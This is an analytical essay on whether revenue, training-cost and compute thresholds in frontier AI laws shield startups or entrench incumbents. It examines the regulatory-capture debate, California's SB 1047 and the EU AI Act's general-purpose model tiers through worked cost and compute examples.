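# Frontier-only thresholds in AI law: do they protect new entrants or incumbents?

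## The incumbent-moat argument and how to test a threshold against it

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as publishing a safety protocol, testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, or reporting serious incidents. Lawmakers usually apply the main duties only to developers above a threshold, such as $500 million of yearly revenue or a certain amount of computing used in training. They do this partly because they expect the most serious risks to come from the most advanced models, and partly to protect competition. Since at least 2023, critics have argued that AI safety rules protect established leaders (incumbents) from companies trying to compete with them (entrants). The usual answer is to exempt small companies, but this does not always work, because a badly placed threshold can catch the entrants that lawmakers meant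 to spare, or leave the heaviest burden on the firm just above it.

### Why a fixed cost weighs most on small firms

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is about the same for firms of any size. A developer writes one safety protocol whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, and it needs at least one person who can interpret the statute. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a firm with $20 million in revenue and 0.02% for a firm with $10 billion. Relative to revenue, the smaller firm's burden is 500 times as heavy.

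A fixed compliance cost C takes a share C/R of a firm's revenue R. If two firms face the same C and one has a tenth of the other's revenue, the smaller firm spends ten times as large a share of its revenue on compliance, whether C is $20,000 or $20 million. The size of C determines whether that difference matters.

If C is large, the small firm has to raise its prices, hire fewer engineers or ask investors for more money, and some founders will not start a company. The incumbents then keep customers they would otherwise have had to compete for. Investors call such a lasting advantage a moat. Matt Perault, who worked on policy at Meta for eight years before joining the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), told Lawfare that large and small companies do not bear compliance costs in the same way. In Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges*, he said that some companies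 in a16z's portfolio may not have a general counsel, let alone a policy team. Those companies would have to hire someone before they could start to comply.

Revenue is a poor measure of what an AI startup can afford, since many spend investors' money long before they earn their own. For a startup with $20 million in revenue and a $100 million training budget, the same $2 million would be 10% of revenue but only 2% of the training budget. Compliance costs are also not all fixed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, pointed out that a duty to report incidents costs a company something only when an incident occurs, and that companies already produce much of the information a transparency law would make them publish. Having that information already lowers the cost of compliance, though probably more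 for an incumbent with an established safety team than for an entrant without one.

Incumbents can gain this advantage without any bad intent. The charge of regulatory capture adds that they see the advantage and lobby for the rule to get it. A threshold can remove the burden on entrants, but we can't tell from that what lobbyists wanted.

### Who has made the argument, and against what

The AI version of the argument took shape in a debate over licensing. In written evidence to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing or registration for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities" (Altman 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). Licensing is the hardest kind of rule for an entrant because the firm must bear the cost and delay before it can sell anything. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center told the Washington Examiner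 (2023) that startups might have neither the time nor the cash for the legal process. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told Vice that OpenAI and Google could use licensing to slow down competitors who lacked the money and lawyers to comply. That July, Fortune (2023) quoted Marc Andreessen, a16z's co-founder, accusing big companies of wanting "a government-protected cartel" in which nobody could enter the AI business without fleets of lawyers.

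Supporters of regulation at the hearing had already conceded much of this. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Altman says that the pressure should fall mostly on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and warns against burdens that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who favoured a new agency, named regulatory capture as a danger. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that rules can help big companies get bigger. The idea of a threshold was therefore there from the start, but it was much less clear what the threshold should measure. The Washington Examiner reported that Altman suggested licences for products that could persuade people or manipulate their beliefs, such as chatbots, a description that would fit many startups' products as well as OpenAI's.

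The broadest statement of the argument came from a16z, which invests in startups and so has money at stake. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) used "Little Tech" to mean startups and described a cycle in which successful firms use laws to keep new ones out. They cited a history of monopolies and cartels but gave no figure for what any AI rule would cost a startup. Their colleagues Appenzeller and Perault (2025) were more specific. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, they accepted that many lawmakers want to spare startups but argued that lawmakers often choose the wrong threshold and should base it on revenue.

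In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, applied the argument to one company, writing on X that the AI developer Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said it was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups, Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

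A week later, Anthropic's chief executive gave a fuller reply in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had supported. He said the law exempts companies with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, he added, so harming them would make no sense. He had earlier told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" doing so.

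The exemption is good evidence about SB 53 but weaker evidence about the "frenzy" as a whole, because other state proposals set different thresholds. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Colorado proposal with a revenue threshold of just $5 million. The point about customers is also weaker than it seems, because the moat argument is mainly about startups that train models to compete with Anthropic's, not startups that build on Anthropic's models as customers.

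By August 2026 the two sides had moved further apart. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Sacks had repeated the charge and warned of long queues of models waiting for government approval. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies down while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". This is a stronger claim than his 2025 statement, because he was now describing rules that would put startups ahead, beyond exempting them from a cost.

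### Compared with what?

Defenders of thresholds reply that startups would suffer most without them. After Newsom questioned whether the law should draw lines by cost and computing power, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that if regulators instead judged each model by its actual dangers, every model would have to be tested for them. Such tests are slow and expensive. Developers would run thousands of them on models that foreseeably pose no such risk, and only the largest companies could afford it. Using a threshold as a first filter confines the testing to a handful of developers.

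This is persuasive when the alternative is a rule that covers everyone, but many moat critics have a different alternative in mind. Sacks opposes a new regulatory agency altogether, and Appenzeller and Perault would regulate the use of AI but not its development. Compared with no rule at all, a threshold can at best keep an entrant's own compliance costs at zero. Much of the disagreement comes from this difference in baseline, and anyone judging a particular law has to choose a baseline first.

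Kahn doubts that compliance costs determine market concentration. San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily, and large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that a fixed cost can coexist with plenty of competition, but it applies poorly to frontier AI, where a handful of firms compete and training a single model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. However, that expense also weakens the moat argument. As Amodei noted in the same exchange, the need for computing power concentrates the industry even without regulation, so regulation only adds to a much larger barrier.

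### What a threshold measures

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and subjects whoever exceeds it to more scrutiny. Such rules are common outside AI. US labour law exempts businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping, while banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer supervision. The revenue threshold exists to relieve small firms and the asset threshold to find dangerous ones, but a single AI threshold usually has to serve both purposes.

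A threshold can be based on the developer's size (revenue, headcount), the resources used to build the model, the model's abilities as measured by tests, or its reach, such as the number of users. Up to January 2025, most AI-specific thresholds used training compute.

A model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. Each adjustment takes arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the total used in training is the model's training compute. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is slightly above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI, since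 rescinded, was ten times as high, at 10^26.

Appenzeller and Perault divide training into three phases. Pre-training builds general ability from enormous datasets and has traditionally cost the most. Supervised fine-tuning then refines the model on selected examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and learns from scores or rankings of them. Different companies can carry out different phases, so a startup may take an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and pay only for the fine-tuning. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run for one such model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama, cost under $1,000, while the research and development behind it at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. Whether such a startup exceeds a threshold depends on whose computing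 the law counts.

### Removal, reversal and relocation

A threshold can remove the moat by exempting entrants from the cost, reverse it by giving entrants an edge over incumbents that still pay, or relocate it by shifting the burden to firms just above the line. One threshold can do all three at once to different firms, as the $2 million example shows when a $500 million revenue line is added.

| Yearly revenue | Burden if every firm must comply | Burden with a $500 million line |
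|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 0 |
| $499 million | 0.4% | 0 |
| $501 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The $20 million firm no longer faces a moat. The advantage has reversed, since the $10 billion firm now pays and the small one does not, but an edge of 0.02% of revenue will not change who wins a market. Amodei's stronger claim would hold in practice only if the rules cost incumbents far more than this or delayed their models. Delay is more likely to produce that result, because a large firm loses more from a missed month of sales than a small one does.

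The firm with $501 million in revenue pays twenty times the share of its revenue that the $10 billion firm pays. Its bill is no higher than it would be under a rule that covered every firm, but the smaller firms that would carry a heavier burden under that rule are now exempt. This leaves it at a disadvantage to both smaller and larger competitors. It may also be the entrant that matters most, because it has grown large enough to threaten the incumbents.

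A $2 million compliance cost is a slight handicap for a firm with $500 million in revenue. A $25 million cost would be 5% of its revenue, enough to affect what it can spend on research. If compliance costs C and the law applies above a revenue threshold T, the heaviest burden is about C/T of a firm's revenue, so a lawmaker who wants to keep every firm's burden below a share s needs a threshold of at least C/s. With a $2 million cost, limiting the burden to 0.1% would require a $2 billion threshold, which would also exempt every developer with revenue between $500 million and $2 billion from the safety duties.

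### Questions to ask of any threshold

Testing a threshold means applying it to real firms to see which ones it exempts, since "startup" covers very different businesses. A revenue threshold exempts a well-funded laboratory with few sales. A training-compute threshold may not, and if that laboratory has $20 million in revenue, it again faces the 10% burden. Conventional measures of size can also mislead. Bommasani and colleagues observe that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount, while a threshold based on company size could cover a huge firm from another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

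The key measure is the extra expense and delay for a firm that has only just crossed the threshold, relative to that firm's resources. How long the firm stays near the threshold also matters. According to Amodei's 2025 statement, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $7 billion within nine months. A firm growing that fast soon outgrows the worst of the burden, but a slower one could carry it for years.

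One way to test the incumbent-moat argument is to check whether firms deliberately stay below the threshold. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, so it can plan a model to finish just under a compute limit. To stay under a revenue limit, it would have to turn away customers. An unusual cluster of models or firms just below a threshold, which economists call bunching, would suggest that the threshold itself is holding entrants back.

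One test of a threshold is whether it stays at the frontier. Each year, more companies can reach a fixed number of FLOP because computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. Appenzeller and Perault recall a 2023 proposal to require government approval for any model above one billion parameters; two years later, most commercial models exceeded that. The same worry surfaced in October 2026 over a draft federal bill. Gold (2026) reported on the reaction in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, and Sacks objected that the bill's 10^25 FLOP threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, in a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

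## Drawing the line by training cost: California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of very expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so it never took effect. Its drafters tried to spare startups by using training cost to decide which models the bill covered, and they rewrote that test over the summer while startups and investors attacked it.

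### What the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), placed its main duties on developers of "covered models". A newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. Because a model had to meet both conditions, the cost condition could only reduce the number of models covered.

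The bill priced computing at the average cloud rental rate when training began, as reasonably estimated by the developer. That rate applied even to companies that had lower internal costs because they owned their data centres, and to startups training on free cloud credits. A fall in prices during training did not change the calculated cost. Developers could therefore work out before training whether the bill would cover a model, which mattered because several duties began before training did.

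The bill set a separate test for companies building on someone else's model. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model, with its own responsible developer, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This test did not apply to fine-tuning a model that was not covered, whatever the cost.

From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to update the two compute figures every year, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency adopted no new figures, the original ones would stay in effect. The dollar figures would rise with inflation, but only the legislature could change them in any other way.

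A developer whose model crossed the threshold took on all of the bill's duties at once. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a redacted safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" (roughly, mass casualties or $500 million of damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack), and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. The bill also required a yearly outside audit of compliance from 2026, a signed yearly statement to the Attorney General, and a report to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident.

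Penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. These maximum penalties rose with the compute cost, whereas the cost of the protocol, the audit and the staff was closer to fixed. The $100 million condition limited that fixed cost as a share of compute spending. For a newly trained model, $2 million of compliance would be at most 2% of the compute cost, but $25 million could be nearly 25%.

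### From operations to dollars

As computing gets cheaper, a model can meet the compute condition without meeting the cost condition. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. In an hour it performs 4 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations, so a run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. At that price the cost condition excludes no models, since every model above 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million to train.

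If the rent halves to $1 per chip-hour, the same run costs $69 million and the bill exempts it. The effective threshold becomes 1.44 × 10^26 operations, because $100 million then buys 100 million chip-hours.

| Rent per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Effective line, new model | Cost of 3 × 10^25 operations | Effective line, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 | $42 million | 3 × 10^25 |
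| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 | $30 million | 3 × 10^25 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 | $21 million | 3 × 10^25 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 | $10.4 million | 3 × 10^25 |
| $0.25 | $17 million | 5.76 × 10^26 | $5.2 million | 5.76 × 10^25 |

A faster chip at the same rent has the same effect as a cheaper one. On any chip, the $100 million condition starts to matter once 10^18 operations cost less than $1, and the $10 million condition once they cost less than about 33 cents.

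This helps entrants. Suppose a leading company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations at $2 an hour, for $167 million, and a rival later trains an equally capable one at $1 an hour, for $83 million. The bill covers the leader and exempts the rival. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), a June 2024 letter from think tanks and advocacy groups, called this "nonsensical" because the first company would stay regulated "in perpetuity" while a competitor six months behind escaped. The letter gave no figures for how fast prices fall, and in this example they would have to fall 40% for the rival to escape. "In perpetuity" is also too strong for the final text, under which the yearly compliance statements stopped once the model and its derivatives were out of use. The bill still gives the later entrant an advantage over the incumbent, but it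 does so by leaving an equally capable model without safety duties.

The cost condition also limited the agency's ability to cover more models by lowering the compute threshold. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the threshold below that would have covered no more newly trained models. At $1 an hour, even the first reduction from 10^26 would have added none. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), acknowledged that the legislature might have to change the dollar figure itself if training runs of this size became cheap and also proved dangerous.

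The bill did not say how to convert operations into chip-hours, which could have worked against entrants because companies differ in how much work they get out of a chip. With chips at $1.30 an hour, a team that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second pays $90 million for 10^26 operations, while a team that sustains only 3 × 10^14 pays $120 million. If developers counted the hours they really used, only the less efficient team would face the duties. A newcomer seems more likely to be that team.

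### The argument over startups

An earlier draft had no cost condition. It covered models trained with 10^26 operations and any model expected to perform about as well as a 10^26 model would have in 2024, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The performance clause would have brought in cheaper models as training methods improved. In June 2024 Wiener replaced it with the double condition of compute and cost. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought this change severely weakened the bill.

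Startups were not reassured. More than 140 companies signed an opposition letter from Y Combinator, which invests in early-stage startups, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Wiener (2024) replied on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, writing that the bill applied to "only large labs, not startups" and that he had added the $100 million condition specifically to avoid covering startups.

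In its reply of 2 August, a16z (2024) called the $100 million figure "largely meaningless". The firm wrote that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above it, and that several companies in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the letter named no startup that had spent $100 million on the computing for one model, which is different from raising that much. Wiener's claim was also too strong. A startup that had raised a billion dollars could easily cross the line before it had any sales, and it is the sort of entrant that might challenge the incumbents. By the time of the veto, he was making the more modest claim that the bill would exempt most smaller startups, as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported.

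a16z was on firmer ground about fine-tuning. In the summer draft, the fine-tuning test had a compute figure but no dollar figure, so falling prices would gradually have brought it within reach of small companies. The rest of the letter's reading is harder to accept. It counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations as evidence that the bill's reach was growing, but that figure applied to the fine-tuning of a covered model, and no publicly released model was then above 10^26. The letter also warned that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The draft's definition of a developer required either training or fine-tuning on a large scale.

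The August amendments fixed the fine-tuning problem. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations as a developer. No agency could change that figure, and only a company's own fine-tuning counted towards it. Other amendments reduced the burden on every covered developer. They abolished a planned regulator, dropped the penalty of perjury for false compliance certificates, and limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Several of these changes followed recommendations from Anthropic, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*. SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* reported that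 some critics still thought the bill would stifle startups and open-source projects.

The $10 million figure seems to have caused a drafting error. The amendment also inserted it into the definition of a "covered model derivative", the modified copies for which the original developer remained partly responsible. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was then neither a covered model nor a derivative. Yet cheap fine-tuning can matter a great deal. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had pointed out in June that, according to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples.

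Two of the opponents' arguments had little to do with where the bill set its thresholds. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* explained that many small startups build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many startups, argued that the bill would penalise companies for releasing such models, since they have little control over a model once someone has downloaded it. If Meta had stopped releasing models for that reason, startups far below every threshold would have lost models to build on. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the committee that the bill treated new models more strictly than models built on an incumbent's, and that fewer new models would be developed as a result. The final text kept that difference. A startup could spend up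 to $10 million adapting a leading company's model without becoming a developer under the bill, but if it spent more than $100 million training a rival model, it took on every duty.

Supporters thought the bill would also help entrants through CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that startups and researchers could use. The bill provided only for a plan for the cluster, and even that depended on money in a later budget.

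OpenAI opposed SB 1047, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024), and Fortune (2024) reported that a large part of Big Tech criticized it. This opposition is evidence against the idea that incumbents wanted to use the bill against smaller rivals. It is weaker evidence of how the bill would have affected those rivals.

### Objections to measuring cost

The general complaint about cost thresholds is that nobody knows which costs to count. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), an a16z partner, asked whether training cost covers researchers' salaries, data, human feedback, earlier training runs or the price of a base model. By then the draft counted only the cost of computing power, which excluded half the items on his list. The final text addressed his questions, and a later one from his colleagues about distillation, as follows.

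| Expense | Counted towards the line? |
|---|---|
| Computing for the model's own training | Yes, at average cloud prices |
| Salaries, data purchases, human feedback | No |
| A base model that another company trained | No; the fine-tuning test applied if the base was a covered model |
| Earlier or failed training runs | No express rule |
| The "teacher" model in distillation | No express rule |

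In their 2025 case against cost thresholds, Appenzeller and Perault gave the example of a developer who spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that cost another developer $40 million to pre-train, which leaves it unclear how much the fine-tuned model cost. This case would have been clear under SB 1047, because the $40 million base model was not a covered model and so the fine-tuning test did not apply. Even if the base model had been covered, $10 million would not have met the test, since the fine-tuning cost had to exceed that amount. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would also have bought only about a quarter of the required 3 × 10^25 operations.

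The bill handled larger collaborations less well. Suppose a startup takes an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds another 9 × 10^25 of its own. The resulting model took 1.8 × 10^26 operations, which would cost $250 million at $2 an hour. Yet apparently neither company would have had any duties under the bill, because the base model and the startup's addition each fell below the threshold. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from splitting fine-tuning runs to avoid the bill, but a startup can download a published model without coordinating with its developer.

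In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large "teacher" model. Appenzeller and Perault feared that regulators would add the teacher's cost to the student's and so push a startup over the threshold. Nothing in SB 1047 required this, because the bill counted the computing used to train a model, and a student trained from scratch on a teacher's answers is a new model with its own, much smaller training cost. It is less clear whether the computing that generated those answers would have counted. An express exclusion would have settled the matter for startups, but it would also have exempted cheap models that come close to an expensive teacher's abilities.

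Appenzeller and Perault also estimated that up to 90% of a model's development cost comes before the final training run, in experiments and failed attempts. They argued that a $100 million threshold would therefore catch smaller developers, but that follows only if the law counts the earlier spending. On the most natural reading, SB 1047 counted only the computing that produced the model. By their estimate, a developer whose final run cost $100 million could have spent up to $1 billion in total, which few startups have. Their objection is a good reason to define the cost narrowly, and SB 1047 mostly did, though a sentence excluding failed runs would have removed the doubt.

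The bill named no index of cloud prices, and rents can vary with the type of chip and the length of the contract. A company planning a $60 million or $300 million training run could ignore this, but one planning a $95 million run would have needed a lawyer to tell it whether its cost estimate was reasonable.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a model's cost and computing power are poor guides to its danger. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, so a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system and applied strict standards to basic functions whenever a large model performed them. He did not argue that the bill would hurt startups or entrench incumbents.

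Some evidence supports the point about specialised models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes how researchers in 2022 altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. This is a reason to add a rule for such systems, but it does not show that the largest general models are safe enough to leave alone. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz agreed that the governor had found the key question but argued that the choice was between requiring developers to build the most capable models safely and letting them build unsafely, then trying to restrict what happens afterwards.

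The veto's reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants to protect new entrants, because judging every model by its dangers would subject small developers to the testing costs that SB 1047 had spared them.

Newsom asked a group of academics to study the question. Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised the bill, was one of its leaders. The group's report, by Bommasani and colleagues, endorsed the view that no single threshold metric is adequate and urged lawmakers to make both the metric and its value adjustable. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped training cost as a criterion and reserved its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

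## Drawing the line by training compute: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act was already in force when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because the bill relied on computing power. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the strictest begin at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. No revenue or headcount test exempts small companies, so a ten-person startup that crosses the threshold takes on the same extra duties as Google.

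At $2 per chip-hour, the highest price used above for SB 1047, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, a seventh of SB 1047's $100 million threshold. A well-funded startup can afford that before it has any sales. How well the Act protects entrants therefore depends on how regulators count compute and how easily a company can contest its classification.

### Two tiers of general-purpose model

The Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. The provider has duties under these rules only if the model is "general-purpose", meaning it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard to test directly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough criterion. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than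 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model that only transcribes speech, for example, is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

At $2 per chip-hour, 10^23 FLOP costs about $139,000, so the lower tier covers many startups that train their own models. Its duties are fairly light. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

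Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation or appoint a representative, but the conditions are strict. A startup that gives its model away to researchers and charges businesses for it loses the exemption, as does one whose licence requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Both are common ways for a young company to earn money from an open model.

The upper tier covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities. The compute figure is therefore only evidence of high-impact capabilities, and a provider can try to show that its model lacks them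 despite exceeding the threshold.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*). Companies reserve computing power well before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. A startup may therefore have to notify the Commission months before it has a model to show.

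The provider may submit arguments with its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof, and it can use forecasts of benchmark scores if training has not finished. The Commission treats safety measures as a way to manage the risk, not as a reason to reclassify the model.

This procedure could help an entrant because, according to the European Commission, "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level. The Commission also says it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A startup that trained its model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a plausible case if the leaders are training with many times as much, but an incumbent at the frontier does not.

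However, the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides, and Article 52 sets no deadline for an answer. A startup that waits until it crosses the threshold to notify the Commission may pay for most of its compliance work before learning that the work was unnecessary. It is better off notifying at the planning stage. Even after a favourable decision, the provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

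The European Commission can also place a model in the upper tier when its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission says this is meant to capture models whose impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced ones. The criteria in *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by Prighter, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

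An entrant that trains its model with less than 10^25 FLOP avoids the compute-based presumption, but the Commission can still designate the model. A startup with a popular product could pass 10,000 business users long before it could afford a frontier training run. Passing that number creates a presumption on only one of the designation criteria, and the Commission must still conclude that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. A designated provider takes on the extra duties when it learns of the decision, and it must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

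### What crossing the threshold costs

A provider in the upper tier must evaluate its model, including through adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack. These duties last for the model's lifetime. In this tier, an open-source licence no longer exempts the provider from the documentation requirements.

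The maximum fine can be a larger share of turnover for small firms. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a provider of any general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for every company with turnover below €500 million, however small.

| Worldwide annual turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
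|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €15 million | 75% |
| €100 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 3% |

Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* explains that under the Act's general penalties, which apply to other kinds of AI business, small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts. A company with €20 million in turnover could then pay at most €600,000 for a breach in the 3% band, one twenty-fifth of the maximum it could face as a model provider. Article 101 has no such exception. It does require the Commission to respect proportionality, so a fine of 75% of turnover is unlikely, but a startup's investors may still ask about the maximum.

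### What counts as training compute

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider generally counts all the computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are much clearer than SB 1047, which did not say how to treat failed runs or the teacher model in distillation.

| Computing spent on | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
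| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded data | Yes |
| Training the existing parameters that a new model starts from or merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating data | No |

The exclusions address much of Appenzeller and Perault's worry about earlier experiments and teacher models. They also avoid discouraging safety work, since testing a model doesn't move it closer to the threshold.

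A provider can estimate a model's total training compute from its hardware or from the model's design. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed actually used. The design method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six FLOP. Either is acceptable if the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25.

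Suppose a startup trains a model with 60 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 6 × 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^13 = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Of those tokens, 2 trillion are synthetic. The startup made them by generating 10 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter open-weight model and keeping the best fifth. Generating text takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so this step used 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP, all of which counts toward the threshold. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

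The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the startup must notify the Commission. If it had counted only the synthetic data it kept, the total would have been 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. As the guidelines are worded, it could also have stayed below the threshold by publishing the synthetic data, but this would have given its rivals the same data.

At $2 per chip-hour, this startup spent about $15 million on computing. If the extra duties cost $2 million, the illustrative figure used earlier, they would add 13% to that bill regardless of the startup's revenue, compared with at most 2% under SB 1047.

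### When a modifier becomes a provider

Most startups adapt someone else's model. The Act does not say when such a company becomes the provider of the modified version. Under the guidelines, it does if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that trained the original. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that many European businesses modify existing models, and that those making small changes should not bear all the obligations.

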